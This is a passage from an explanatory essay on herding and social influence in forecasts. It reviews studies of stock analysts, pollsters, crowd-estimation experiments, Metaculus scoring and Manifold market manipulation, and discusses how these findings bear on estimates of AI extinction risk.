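Averaging the two sides protects the test against shocks that affect everyone. If an unexpected recession cuts earnings, perhaps 80 of the high forecasts will be too high but only 38 of the low ones too low, and *S* is still 0.59. Shared information doesn't bias the test either, because an honest forecast should be too high half the time, no matter how many other people have seen the same evidence.

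Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to American stock analysts' earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and found anti-herding, meaning that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) found the same in Germany between 1994 and 2005, where about 60% of forecasts were either above both the consensus and the actual earnings or below both. Anti-herding was stronger for companies with more analysts following them, as the contest theory predicts.

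Currency forecasters seem to behave similarly. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied monthly forecasts for nine currencies up to 2024. *S* was above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they forecast honestly.

### Can random error look like anti-herding?

Random error can look like anti-herding in this test, which matters a good deal for these results. Clements (2018) shows in *Do macro-forecasters herd?* that *S* can exceed 0.5 even when forecasters ignore each other, if their forecasts differ because of random error instead of useful private information. Suppose everyone's evidence supports the consensus of 100, but one forecaster uses a faulty model and publishes 105. The outcome is more likely to be below 105 than above it, so the forecast counts towards anti-herding, although the forecaster wasn't trying to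 stand out.

Random error has the opposite effect on another common test, which checks whether forecasters who were above the consensus later revise their forecasts downwards. If the consensus is 100 and a forecaster predicts 105 partly because of random error, next month's forecast will contain a new error and will, on average, be closer to 100. This looks like herding even if the forecaster ignored the consensus.

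Clements found this contradictory pattern in about 150 people's inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The revision test classed about 60% as herding. A test based on the same idea as *S* classed around half as anti-herding, and *S* itself was above 0.5 for more than 80%. Many of these people can hardly have been doing both. A third test, which this kind of random error doesn't distort, found little herding or anti-herding. Allayioti and Garratt's currency data show a similar conflict. Their revision test pointed to herding in almost nine out of ten cases if forecasters knew the current consensus, but in fewer than half if they knew only an earlier one.

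The anti-herding results are therefore weaker than they look. Random error raises *S* while herding lowers it, so *S* could miss some real herding, though this alone doesn't make herding more likely. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, report that stronger anti-herding went with less accurate forecasts in Canada and the United States. Either deliberate exaggeration or larger random errors would produce that result.

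### The studies that find herding

Clements lists 20 studies of herding among economic and business forecasters. By his descriptions, seven found herding, ten found anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, and three found both or neither. Eight of the ten share an author, Jan-Christoph Rülke, so they provide less independent evidence than ten unrelated studies would. The studies also define herding differently, and some of the seven don't test for it in the sense used here. One of these showed that economists' adjustments to their models brought their forecasts closer to other people's. The economists may have been responding sensibly to information that the models had left out.

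Evidence of herding among stock analysts comes from other methods. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim studied recommendations to buy or sell shares. Share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation went away from the consensus than when it went towards it. Jegadeesh and Kim infer that investors know analysts tend to herd and give less weight to those who follow the consensus. Another possible explanation is that an unusual recommendation is bigger news. Recommendations also fall into only a few categories, so copying is harder to detect and cascades start more easily than with earnings forecasts.

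*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for herding using mergers between brokerages, which change how many analysts cover a company. In the study's model, adding analysts brings forecasts closer together only if analysts benefit from matching each other. The change in the spread of forecasts after mergers suggested that analysts do have this incentive. Their forecasts could still end up too far apart if other pressures are stronger.

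Users of the earnings-forecast site Estimize also gave too little weight to their own information after looking at other people's forecasts, according to *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*.

### Do younger forecasters stay closer to the crowd?

If forecasters herd to protect their reputations, those with less secure jobs should herd more. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts far from the consensus, even when those forecasts were no less accurate.

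In the 1998 working-paper version, Hong and colleagues reported that older analysts departed further from the consensus and tended to publish earlier. Publishing earlier could explain part of their departure from the consensus, because an analyst who publishes earlier has fewer forecasts to learn from.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had accurate records, or worked at large brokerages. They call a forecast bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Bold forecasts were more accurate, so many of these analysts may simply have known more.

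Lamont found in 2002 that older and better-established economic forecasters made more extreme but less accurate forecasts. This is consistent with established forecasters exaggerating because they risk less by doing so. However, Lamont tested whether forecasters' distance from the consensus changes over their careers. Clements points out that this test can't establish whether anyone gives the consensus too much weight, since younger forecasters could be closer to it either because they move towards it or because older forecasters deliberately move away.

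The pattern didn't hold in Germany, where Naujoks and colleagues found no link between herding and an analyst's experience or brokerage size. Analysts there who covered more companies or industries did herd more, perhaps because they had less time for each one.

### Election pollsters

Pollsters are a useful comparison because sampling theory predicts how much their results should differ. If half of voters support a party, polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people will give results with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. About a third of polls should be off by more than 1.6 points, even if every pollster does everything right.

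Late in some election campaigns, polls have agreed more closely than chance would predict. The final polls before Australia's 2019 election all gave Labor between 51% and 52% of the vote after minor parties' votes were redistributed. Labor got about 48.5% and lost. The astronomer Brian Schmidt calculated that the odds against 16 campaign polls agreeing so closely by chance were more than 100,000 to 1. In 2014 Nate Silver reported that American polls tended to converge as election day approached, until they differed by less than sampling error alone should produce.

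Polls may converge or agree closely even if pollsters don't copy each other. Voters make up their minds near polling day, and pollsters may adopt similar methods. Both would reduce the differences between polls, but not below sampling error. Weighting can reduce them further. Many pollsters adjust their samples to match how people voted last time, which removes much of the luck in who answers. If 90% of each party's past voters stay loyal, this adjustment cuts the standard deviation from 1.6 points to about 0.9. Weighting explains unusually close agreement better than late convergence, because pollsters who weight this way usually do so throughout the campaign.

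At least one pollster has admitted holding back an unusual result. Just before Britain's 2015 election, almost every published poll had the Conservatives and Labour within a point or two of each other. Survation had a poll with the Conservatives six points ahead, close to the eventual result, but its chief executive later said he had "chickened out" of publishing it. The polling industry's inquiry, chaired by Patrick Sturgis, blamed the polls' error mainly on unrepresentative samples, but it couldn't rule out herding as a reason the polls agreed so closely.

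Survation's poll also shows that herding can happen after people have answered. The voters in its sample hadn't copied anyone, but the published figures left out their answers.

### When nobody can check the forecast

Like stock analysts, AI researchers and commentators have reputations to protect and can easily look up a consensus. But people can usually check an analyst's forecast against the outcome within a year or two, whereas nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to reward or embarrass the person who made it. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare forecasts, and as long as it hasn't happened, both a 5% and a 30% forecast can still look reasonable. *S* requires outcomes, so it can't be used for these forecasts.

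Theories conflict on whether forecasters will repeat the public expectation when nobody can check their forecasts. According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat it, because a different answer might expose the noise in their information. If the public expectation were 5%, such a researcher would say 5% whatever their own evidence suggested. But Marinovic and colleagues also describe a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole in which evaluators never see the outcome and people exaggerate. Unlike the forecasters in the first model, these people know how good their information is, so a bold choice can look like expertise. Which model fits AI risk better may depend on whether a researcher's audience admires confidence or distrusts it.

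A prize for accuracy can't push extinction forecasts apart, since nobody will ever award one, but competition for attention still can.

These pressures should be weaker in surveys such as ESPAI, which don't publish individual answers under people's names. Economic forecasting offers a rough comparison. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters than in Business Week's non-anonymous survey. That could mean anonymity frees people to disagree with the consensus, but the two surveys also had different participants. Forecasters also often give anonymous surveys the same figures they have already prepared for publication. A researcher who has given a p(doom) in an interview might do likewise, and their survey answer would then reflect whatever pressures shaped the public one.

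Researchers can also detect copying without using outcomes, by asking AI experts for their estimates before and after showing them other people's.

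## Does seeing other people's estimates make a crowd less accurate?

Seeing other people's estimates usually makes individuals more accurate, but it can make their average either better or worse. The average tends to improve when everyone has similar influence and the people nearest the truth change their answers least. It can get worse when many people follow the same source. Researchers tested this in experiments by controlling what each participant saw and asking questions with checkable answers, such as the number of sweets in a jar or a company's profits. Applying the results to AI risk is therefore an inference.

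### Closer agreement without a clear gain

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw their group's average answer for two questions, every member's answers for another two, and no one else's answers for the last two. The students earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

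People who saw others' answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers, so a range built outward from the middle answers had to extend about one answer further on each side to include it.

This result depends partly on how Lorenz and colleagues averaged the answers. A few students made enormous guesses, so the ordinary mean of the first answers to the murder question was 838, when the truth was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and so limits the effect of huge ones. For the murder question it was 174. But the students who received an average saw the ordinary mean, which was usually much too high. As they moved their answers towards it, the geometric mean rose from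 slightly too low towards the truth. The groups' error fell a little, mostly in this condition, and Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to the mismatch between the two averages. On questions that people tend to overestimate, the same feedback might have made the groups less accurate.

The students as individuals must have improved, because of a simple identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − spread

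Here the spread is the variance of the answers around their average. If the spread shrinks and the error of the average stays the same, individual errors must have shrunk too. According to *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), Farrell confirmed this in 2011 by reanalysing the students' answers.

Discussion helps individuals as well. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) let groups of 8 to 10 American students chat online for 90 seconds between two rounds of estimates. These students' second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. The typical error on the US inflation rate fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.8 after discussion. Gürçay and colleagues say this challenges the Zurich experiment, but they mainly measured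 the accuracy of individuals, and the Zurich students improved individually too. The American students could also exchange reasons, which a published median doesn't provide.

### What happens when one person has most of the influence?

In an earlier paper with the same title as Becker's thesis, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) argue that the Zurich groups were too small to show a gain. Their simulations suggest that an experiment with groups of 12 would more likely than not miss a real improvement. They used groups of 40 instead, and varied who could influence whom.

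The experiment had 1,360 participants, recruited online, who estimated things like the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone. Most participants then saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and revised their own, then did both again. In 13 groups, everyone was linked to four others. In another 13, one randomly chosen person was linked to the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

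| Group | Error of the average before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose answer pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose answer pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No information about other answers | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the first answers. In the equally connected groups, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as it did in Zurich, but the average also became about a tenth more accurate. Individual errors fell by 23%.

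When a group had one person at the centre, that person pulled the group towards the truth in 30 of 57 estimates and away from it in 27. The central person could help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central answer of 120 still pulls the group in the right direction. Picking a reliable person for the centre would have been difficult, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another.

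### Why the average can improve

When people revise their estimates towards the group's average, that average changes only if some of them move a larger share of the way than others.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people answer 100, 70 and 70, an average of 80. If all three move halfway to 80, they end up at 90, 75 and 75, and the average is still 80. But if the accurate person is swayed less than the others and moves only a fifth of the way, to 96, the average rises to 82.

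Becker and colleagues found that people whose first answers were nearer the truth revised them less, even compared with others who were equally far from the answers they saw. The correlation was a modest 0.25 and varied a lot between questions. When people estimated how much of a rectangle was a certain shade of purple, the accurate ones mostly kept to their first answers, and the average estimate improved in six of seven groups whose members were equally connected. When they estimated what percentage of the characters in a picture were the number 10, accurate and inaccurate people revised by similar amounts, and the average got worse in six of the same seven groups. Across all questions, the average improved in 39 of 59 cases and got worse in 19.

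Equal influence doesn't guarantee a more accurate average. Centola calls the concentration of influence the key network property for crowd accuracy (*Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, 2022). But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of this concentration also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed (*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, 2022).

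The effect of seeing other people's estimates depends partly on how those estimates are distributed. When people guess the number of sweets in a jar, most guess too low and a few guess very high, so the mean is above the median and often closer to the truth. People who move towards the mean then make the median more accurate, even if the mean doesn't change. Estimates of extinction risk are lopsided in the same way, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% in the 2023 ESPAI. The median would rise if later respondents saw the mean and moved towards it, and the mean would fall if they saw the median and moved towards that. Nobody knows whether the mean or the median is closer to the truth, so nobody can say which change would make the crowd more accurate.

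### How individuals can improve while their average gets worse

Becker and colleagues' participants all answered at the same time, but users of the earnings-forecast site Estimize submitted their forecasts one after another. Until November 2015, they could look at earlier forecasts and the current average before making their own.

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang first used the site's records to see who had looked at other people's estimates. For each of 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, they compared forecasts made with and without looking. Individual forecasts made after looking had the smaller average squared error for 54% of the announcements, but the average of the forecasts made without looking was more accurate for 59% of them. However, people chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have looked more often.

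To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, they hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the other forecasts. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was more accurate than the average of the matched forecasts.

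The blind forecasters could then see the hidden information and revise their forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten of the 13 companies in the pilot, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. These results persuaded Estimize to hide the current average from everyone until they had made a forecast. Its averages became more accurate over the following year, though other changes to the site could have contributed.

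Both results can be true. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share. Forecaster A publishes an estimate of 108, and B, C and D then move their own estimates halfway towards it.

| Forecaster | Own estimate | Error | Published forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 8 | 108 | 8 |
| B | 92 | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 88 | 12 | 98 | 2 |
| D | 112 | 12 | 110 | 10 |
| Average of the four | 100 | 0 | 104 | 4 |

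No forecaster has become less accurate, and the typical individual error has halved, from 10 cents to 5. But the average, which was exactly right before, is now 4 cents too high. The four original errors cancelled out, but now A's error is part of every forecast. In the identity above, the average squared error fell from 104 to 42, but the spread fell further, from 104 to 26, leaving a squared error of 16 for the average.

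The difference from the equally connected groups is largely due to the order in which people gave their estimates. If all four had seen the average of everyone's own estimates and moved halfway towards it, the average would have stayed at 100. On Estimize, early forecasts influenced later ones but not the other way round, so early errors were more likely to last.

Da and Huang call this herding, but most of it doesn't meet the stricter definition used here. Their estimates imply that users who hadn't looked at others' forecasts gave their own information about 74% more weight than its accuracy justified. Users who had looked still gave it about 18% too much weight, rather than too little. Looking therefore made individual forecasts more sensible but made the average less accurate.

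Users were more likely to give their own information too little weight when they saw forecasts from influential users, whom many others on the site followed. The influential users were no more accurate than anyone else. Their forecasts had the most effect when they came early, according to the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works.

### How strongly does a supplied number pull?

Most of Becker and colleagues' participants moved to somewhere between their own answer and the average they saw. In their first revision, these people moved about 37% of the way toward that average.

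Yasseri and Reher (2022), in *Fooling with facts*, found a stronger pull in a mobile game whose players predict things like share prices and flight times. Over about a month in 2018, 549 players answered at least one of the study's 62 questions. Every player saw one hint and could unlock another. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, the first hint was the previous Thursday's flight time. The second was randomly either the longest or the shortest time from a ten-day period, depending on the player.

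Yasseri and Reher divided the gap between the two groups' median predictions by the gap between their hints. The result would be 0 if players ignored the hints and 1 if they copied them, and it averaged 0.61. The longest and shortest flights differed in length by 28 minutes, so an average effect would separate the two groups' predictions by about 17 minutes. The effect may have been stronger than in Becker and colleagues' study because the players hadn't already committed to an answer. They had also chosen to unlock the hint, so they presumably wanted help.

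The hints were true and usually relevant, so people who moved their predictions towards them were partly learning: a past flight time, for example, is evidence about the next one. But the two groups made systematically different predictions about the same flight, even though they could have recognised that the longest or shortest time in ten days was unusual. Some of the shift was therefore probably anchoring, though the experiment can't show how much.

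Arbitrary numbers provide a cleaner test because they hold no information about the question. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. By the same measure, the pull was 0.36.

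A published estimate of AI risk is less informative than a fact such as a flight time, but more informative than a random number from a wheel of fortune. It reflects some of what other people think, but how well it reflects the risk itself is disputed. The source of an estimate may also affect how much it influences people. For 12 questions, Yasseri and Reher replaced the factual hint with an invented prediction from a member of the game's team, such as "Sally". These predictions shifted players' answers more than the facts had.

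When the hint was far from what players would otherwise have said, the median still moved, but players disagreed more, because some followed the hint and others resisted it. A p(doom) of 90% might likewise increase disagreement among readers who had been thinking of 5%, while a figure of 10% might reduce it.

These results don't show how long the hints' influence lasts. The players saw the hints just before they answered, whereas a survey respondent may have read a headline months earlier.

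### Do the conditions for a better average hold for AI risk?

Nobody has measured which estimates AI researchers have seen before they answer a survey, so it is unclear whether one source dominates. If one does, it is probably the ESPAI's median estimate of 5%, which many headlines repeated. A researcher who knows only that figure is much like the 39 people who could see only the central person's answer. But the median summarises 1,321 answers, so it should be less likely to be far off than one randomly chosen person's guess, unless most respondents made the same mistake.

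A prominent researcher's p(doom) is more like a central person's guess. Influential users on Estimize were no more accurate than others, which is a reason not to assume the most widely quoted people have the best estimates.

Surveys also resemble Estimize in their timing. Last year's figure can influence people who answer this year, but they can't change it. An error in a well-known early result could therefore persist through several later rounds.

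*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how people respond to others to improve a group's estimate. On AI risk, that approach could favour the most stubborn people, because it is hard to tell whether those who know most also hold firm. Someone estimating the number of sweets in a jar may have a rough sense of whether they are guessing. It is much harder to have that sense when estimating the risk of human extinction, so a person may hold firm out of commitment or temperament instead of knowledge.

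Suppose AI safety specialists put the risk at 20% and don't change their estimate, while other researchers raise theirs from 2% to 6% after seeing the specialists' figure. The average rises. The new average is more accurate if the specialists are more worried because they know more, but it may be less accurate if they entered the field because they were already worried. The same problem arises if confident sceptics stay near zero and everyone else moves down towards them.

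## Do forecasting sites and prediction markets influence their own forecasts?

Forecasting sites and prediction markets show people the current aggregate and then collect more forecasts from them, so earlier forecasts could influence later ones. Metaculus hides its aggregate at first to limit this. The clearest experimental evidence that a price can affect later prices comes from the play-money market Manifold, where bets that researchers placed at random still affected prices two months later. Their sample included questions about AI progress but excluded long-term questions, so applying the result to extinction forecasts is an extrapolation.

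### How Metaculus makes its community prediction

Metaculus orders users' latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. For a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, the point with half of the total weight on either side. If 100 people have forecast, the newest 12 forecasts carry about half of the weight, so those 12 users can move the community prediction a long way even if the other 88 don't update their forecasts.

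Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, because the first few forecasts might "ground" or bias later ones. But the community prediction gives newer forecasts more weight, which partly undoes this protection. Forecasts made while it was hidden lose weight as new ones arrive, and by default they expire after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecasters renew them. An established community prediction therefore comes mostly from people who could see an earlier version of it, apart from any who chose to hide it in their settings.

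Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* treats some of this influence as a strength, saying that comments create "a feedback loop where forecasters learn from each other". However, users who compete for prizes have a reason to keep their arguments to themselves. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), half of Metaculus' top ten forecasters commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster admitted commenting less because sharing wasn't rewarded. If forecasters don't publish their reasons, others can still copy their numbers but have no way to check them.

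### What does a copied forecast earn?

Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes three versions. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% guess, and for a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithm of the forecaster's *p* and that of each other forecaster's *p*. The older Relative score compares a forecast with the median of the others.

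Suppose five people forecast 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and a sixth does no research and copies the median of 80%.

| Score for copying 80% | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| Peer | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Relative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who always copies the Metaculus community prediction gets a good Baseline score but only a slightly positive Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another. The Peer score is positive because a median is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts behind it, and that small gain can add up over hundreds of questions. Replying to a user on behalf of Metaculus, ChristianWilliams agreed that constant copying would get a high Baseline score and mentioned a possible accuracy measure that leaves out forecasts on or near the community prediction. In many tournaments,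 Metaculus also extends the period when the community prediction is hidden and can make that period count for half or all of the credit for taking part.

Someone with better information scores lower on average by copying others. If the sixth person has good reason to believe 95%, forecasting 95% earns an average Peer score of about 14, while copying 80% earns between 4 and 5. The scoring rules therefore discourage herding, but not deference that a user thinks is justified. A user who would say 95% alone, but settles on 88% after seeing the median, gets the best expected score by entering 88%. Because Metaculus rewards all-things-considered beliefs, its community prediction is not, and was not meant to be, an average of independent impressions.

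### Looking for herding in Metaculus records

Data from 626 resolved yes-or-no questions show little sign that herding grows as more people join in. The range containing the middle half of forecasts was about 22 percentage points wide with four forecasters and 21 points wide with 32, whereas it should have narrowed more if later users mostly copied the median. The median also moved by an average of 7 points as the number of forecasters doubled from 16 to 32, and the direction of one move didn't predict the direction of the next. If people had been holding back out of respect for the old median, it should have moved towards new evidence gradually, with several moves in the same direction.

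A separate check counted forecasts exactly at the median. Users favor multiples of five, so they will often choose 20% when it is the median, even if nobody copies it. Restricting the comparison to questions where the median was not a multiple of five removes most of this effect, and users still chose the median unusually often. Some were probably copying, although the count can't separate copying from having good reason to trust the median.

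Both checks can miss a large amount of influence. If every newcomer moved halfway to the median, forecasts would be closer together than they would otherwise be, but the spread wouldn't necessarily narrow as more people joined, and the newcomers wouldn't land on the median. Someone whose own analysis suggests 41%, but who enters 32% after seeing a median of 23%, would look independent in both checks. To detect this influence, researchers need forecasts from people who couldn't see the aggregate, as in the Estimize experiment.

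The 626 questions also had horizons of less than a year, and the analysis used only the first quarter of each question's lifetime. Users forecasting long-range AI questions have less evidence of their own and much more time to watch the community prediction. Still, forecasters who can see the median can disagree about AI risk. *Probability of AI caused disaster* describes a Metaculus question on whether an extreme AI disaster, if one happened, would wipe out most of humanity. The community prediction was 50%, but the lower and upper quantiles of individual forecasts were 15% and 87.5%.

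### When a price is also evidence

A market price summarises traders' beliefs, weighted by how much they bet, and the next trader can treat it as evidence. This doesn't usually produce the kind of cascade that leads everyone to sign the same letter. Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that adjusting the price after each trade can prevent such a cascade. After earlier purchases raise the price, someone with contrary evidence can profit by selling, which moves the price to reflect that evidence. Later laboratory studies found much less herding when prices adjusted this way.

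The same profit motive is supposed to lead traders to correct prices that someone has pushed for other reasons. In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and Porter reported a laboratory market in which they paid some participants to push the price up. These participants bid higher, but the others changed the prices at which they were willing to trade to compensate, and the market price stayed as accurate as before. This correction works only if traders suspect a bias and know its direction. In a later laboratory experiment, well-funded manipulators whose only goal was to manipulate the price destroyed its value as a forecast and misled people who relied on it.

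In a field experiment, Camerer placed large random bets on racehorses and cancelled them before the race, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But most questions about AI lack the quick result of a horse race and the broad agreement about odds that racetrack bettors may have.

### The Manifold experiment

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They placed bets, unrelated to their own beliefs, that raised the price by five percentage points in one randomly chosen group of markets and lowered it by five in another. They left a third group alone. If the bets had no lasting influence, the resulting ten-point gap between the first two groups should have closed.

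| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Rasooly and Rozzi made tiny bets and excluded any market that would have cost more than two dollars to move. Manifold sets prices automatically from a pool of Yes and No shares, and in the simplest version the price of Yes is the fraction of the pool made up of No shares. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of each, so the price is 50%. A trader who spends 106 units of play money adds 106 shares of each kind to the pool and receives 201 Yes shares. The pool now holds 905 Yes and 1,106 No shares, which keeps the product of the two numbers the same, and the price is 55%. This trade cost about a dollar at the exchange rate of the time.

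They repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could win real money, with shifts of four points. Prices there seemed to recover faster, but the gap was still visible on each of the six days for which they had complete data.

The gap could have lasted even if traders learned nothing from the false price. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 cautious traders with limited money who ignored the price when forming their beliefs. After a five-point shift, the price recovered only about 40% of the way, because the traders thought it was wrong but wouldn't risk enough to correct it fully. The price recovered less when traders gave it some weight in their beliefs, and not at all when they believed it completely.

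A comparison with Metaculus is better evidence of learning. About 9% of the markets had a matching Metaculus question, so traders could check the price against an outside figure. Those markets recovered 47% of the shift within a week, compared with 23% for the rest. This suggests that people rely more on a price when they have no other information. However, the difference was marginally significant, and questions that appear on both sites may differ from the rest in other ways. Markets with more traders also recovered faster.

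Prices in AI extinction markets can be compared with outside figures, such as the ESPAI median. But Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025, partly because they suspected that very long-run markets would be easier to manipulate.

### Why extinction markets don't correct themselves

Nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct. A trader who thinks extinction is likely therefore has no reason to hold Yes shares until the market resolves, and has some reason to buy No shares, which pay out if the trader is wrong. On its own, this should push the price of Yes shares too low.

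Traders who bet on No, meanwhile, must wait years to be paid. Suppose a market asks whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2040, 13 years from now, and a No share pays a dollar if it doesn't. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 13 years is worth about 60 cents today, so even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive shouldn't pay more than that for a No share. When the Yes price is below about 40%, a No share costs more than 60 cents, and this trader would earn more from a savings account. Confident sceptics therefore have little reason to correct a price of 5%, 15% or 30%. The pseudonymous Scrooge McDuck makes both points about Manifold's extinction markets in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* and concludes that they "trade more like opinion polls".

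Traders can still make money by selling their shares early. Someone might buy Yes at 8%, expecting an alarming survey to push the price to 12%, and sell at a 50% profit even if the danger itself hasn't changed. Matching other people's opinions matters a great deal to such traders, so Morris and Shin's model predicts that they will give published figures more weight than the figures' accuracy justifies.

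Metaculus awards points instead of trading shares, but its scoring has a similar flaw. Suppose a user believes that extinction has a 10% chance. If humanity survives, an honest answer earns a Baseline score of +85, while 0.1%, the lowest answer the site allows, earns +99.9. The lower answer would score very badly if humanity went extinct, but no one would be alive to receive the score. Many users presumably answer honestly anyway, since they care little about points on a question that closes decades from now, but then they do so out of sincerity and not because of the scoring rule.

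### Questions that can pay out

Some markets avoid the problem by covering only outcomes that people would live to see. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* assumes survival, so its prices don't measure how likely survival is. In September 2025 traders gave 33% to an AI winter (a long slump in AI progress), 27% to benign superintelligence and 17% to an international moratorium. A commenter on another Manifold market, about mass deaths from AI before 2030, pointed out that it effectively covers only disasters that leave the site able to pay.

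Other markets pay out based on people's stated opinions. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* gave a 69% chance that the median answer in the next ESPAI would be above 5%. Another Manifold market will be settled by a poll of experts in 2100 on what extinction probability people should have held in 2023. *AI Doom Markets* lists a market on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI, will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year.

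Traders in these markets have good reason to study published opinion. On Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, a commenter cited an informal poll of 58 people at a 2023 AI conference, which put p(doom) at 32%. The same commenter warned that this was too high, because the respondents were mostly safety researchers and everyone who chose "0–20" was counted as 10%. This is a rare example, on AI risk itself, of someone citing one aggregate of opinion in a discussion about a later one, though there is no evidence that the price moved in response.

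Researchers have also tried paying people to predict each other's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,284 online participants, some of whom earned more for matching the predictions of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. These participants were about as accurate as those paid for matching real outcomes, and they put in as much effort. But if the superforecasters' median is already public, copying it is the easiest way to earn the money.

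The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between superforecasters and subject experts, also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. The better predictors may have understood the arguments better. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. When most answers in a group are low, anyone with a low estimate who assumes this will predict the others well, even without understanding them.

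### From the market to the news

Prices can influence many more people once news outlets publish them. Polymarket, a large real-money market, has an agreement with Dow Jones that covers *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch, and its rival Kalshi has deals with CNN, CNBC and Fox (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026, *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*). In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*).

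Ibrahim and Zaki matched quotations in the news to Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025. In the days after a price move of at least five points that came with a burst of trading in one direction, journalists quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than usual. The same piece of news could have caused both the trading and the articles, so the increase doesn't show that traders can create coverage. A market's existing prominence predicted quotation far better than the size of the move did.

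They also estimated the cost of moving a price by five points and getting the press to quote it. They divided the amount of trading needed for such a move by the share of moves that journalists quoted. For example, if a move takes $20,000 of trading and journalists quote one in 50, the estimated cost is $1 million. The estimates were between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because the press rarely quotes markets that are cheap to move.

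AI extinction markets probably have limited influence, because few people outside the site would notice a change in them. The Manifold market on survival to 2035 had 28 traders and the one on the next ESPAI had 49, so a few dollars might move either. Metaculus's date for the first general AI system reaches more readers, and no single user can move it by spending money, because each user gets only one current forecast. But a dozen users who had all read the same alarming headline could still change it.

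## Do AI experts change their estimates when shown those of other experts?

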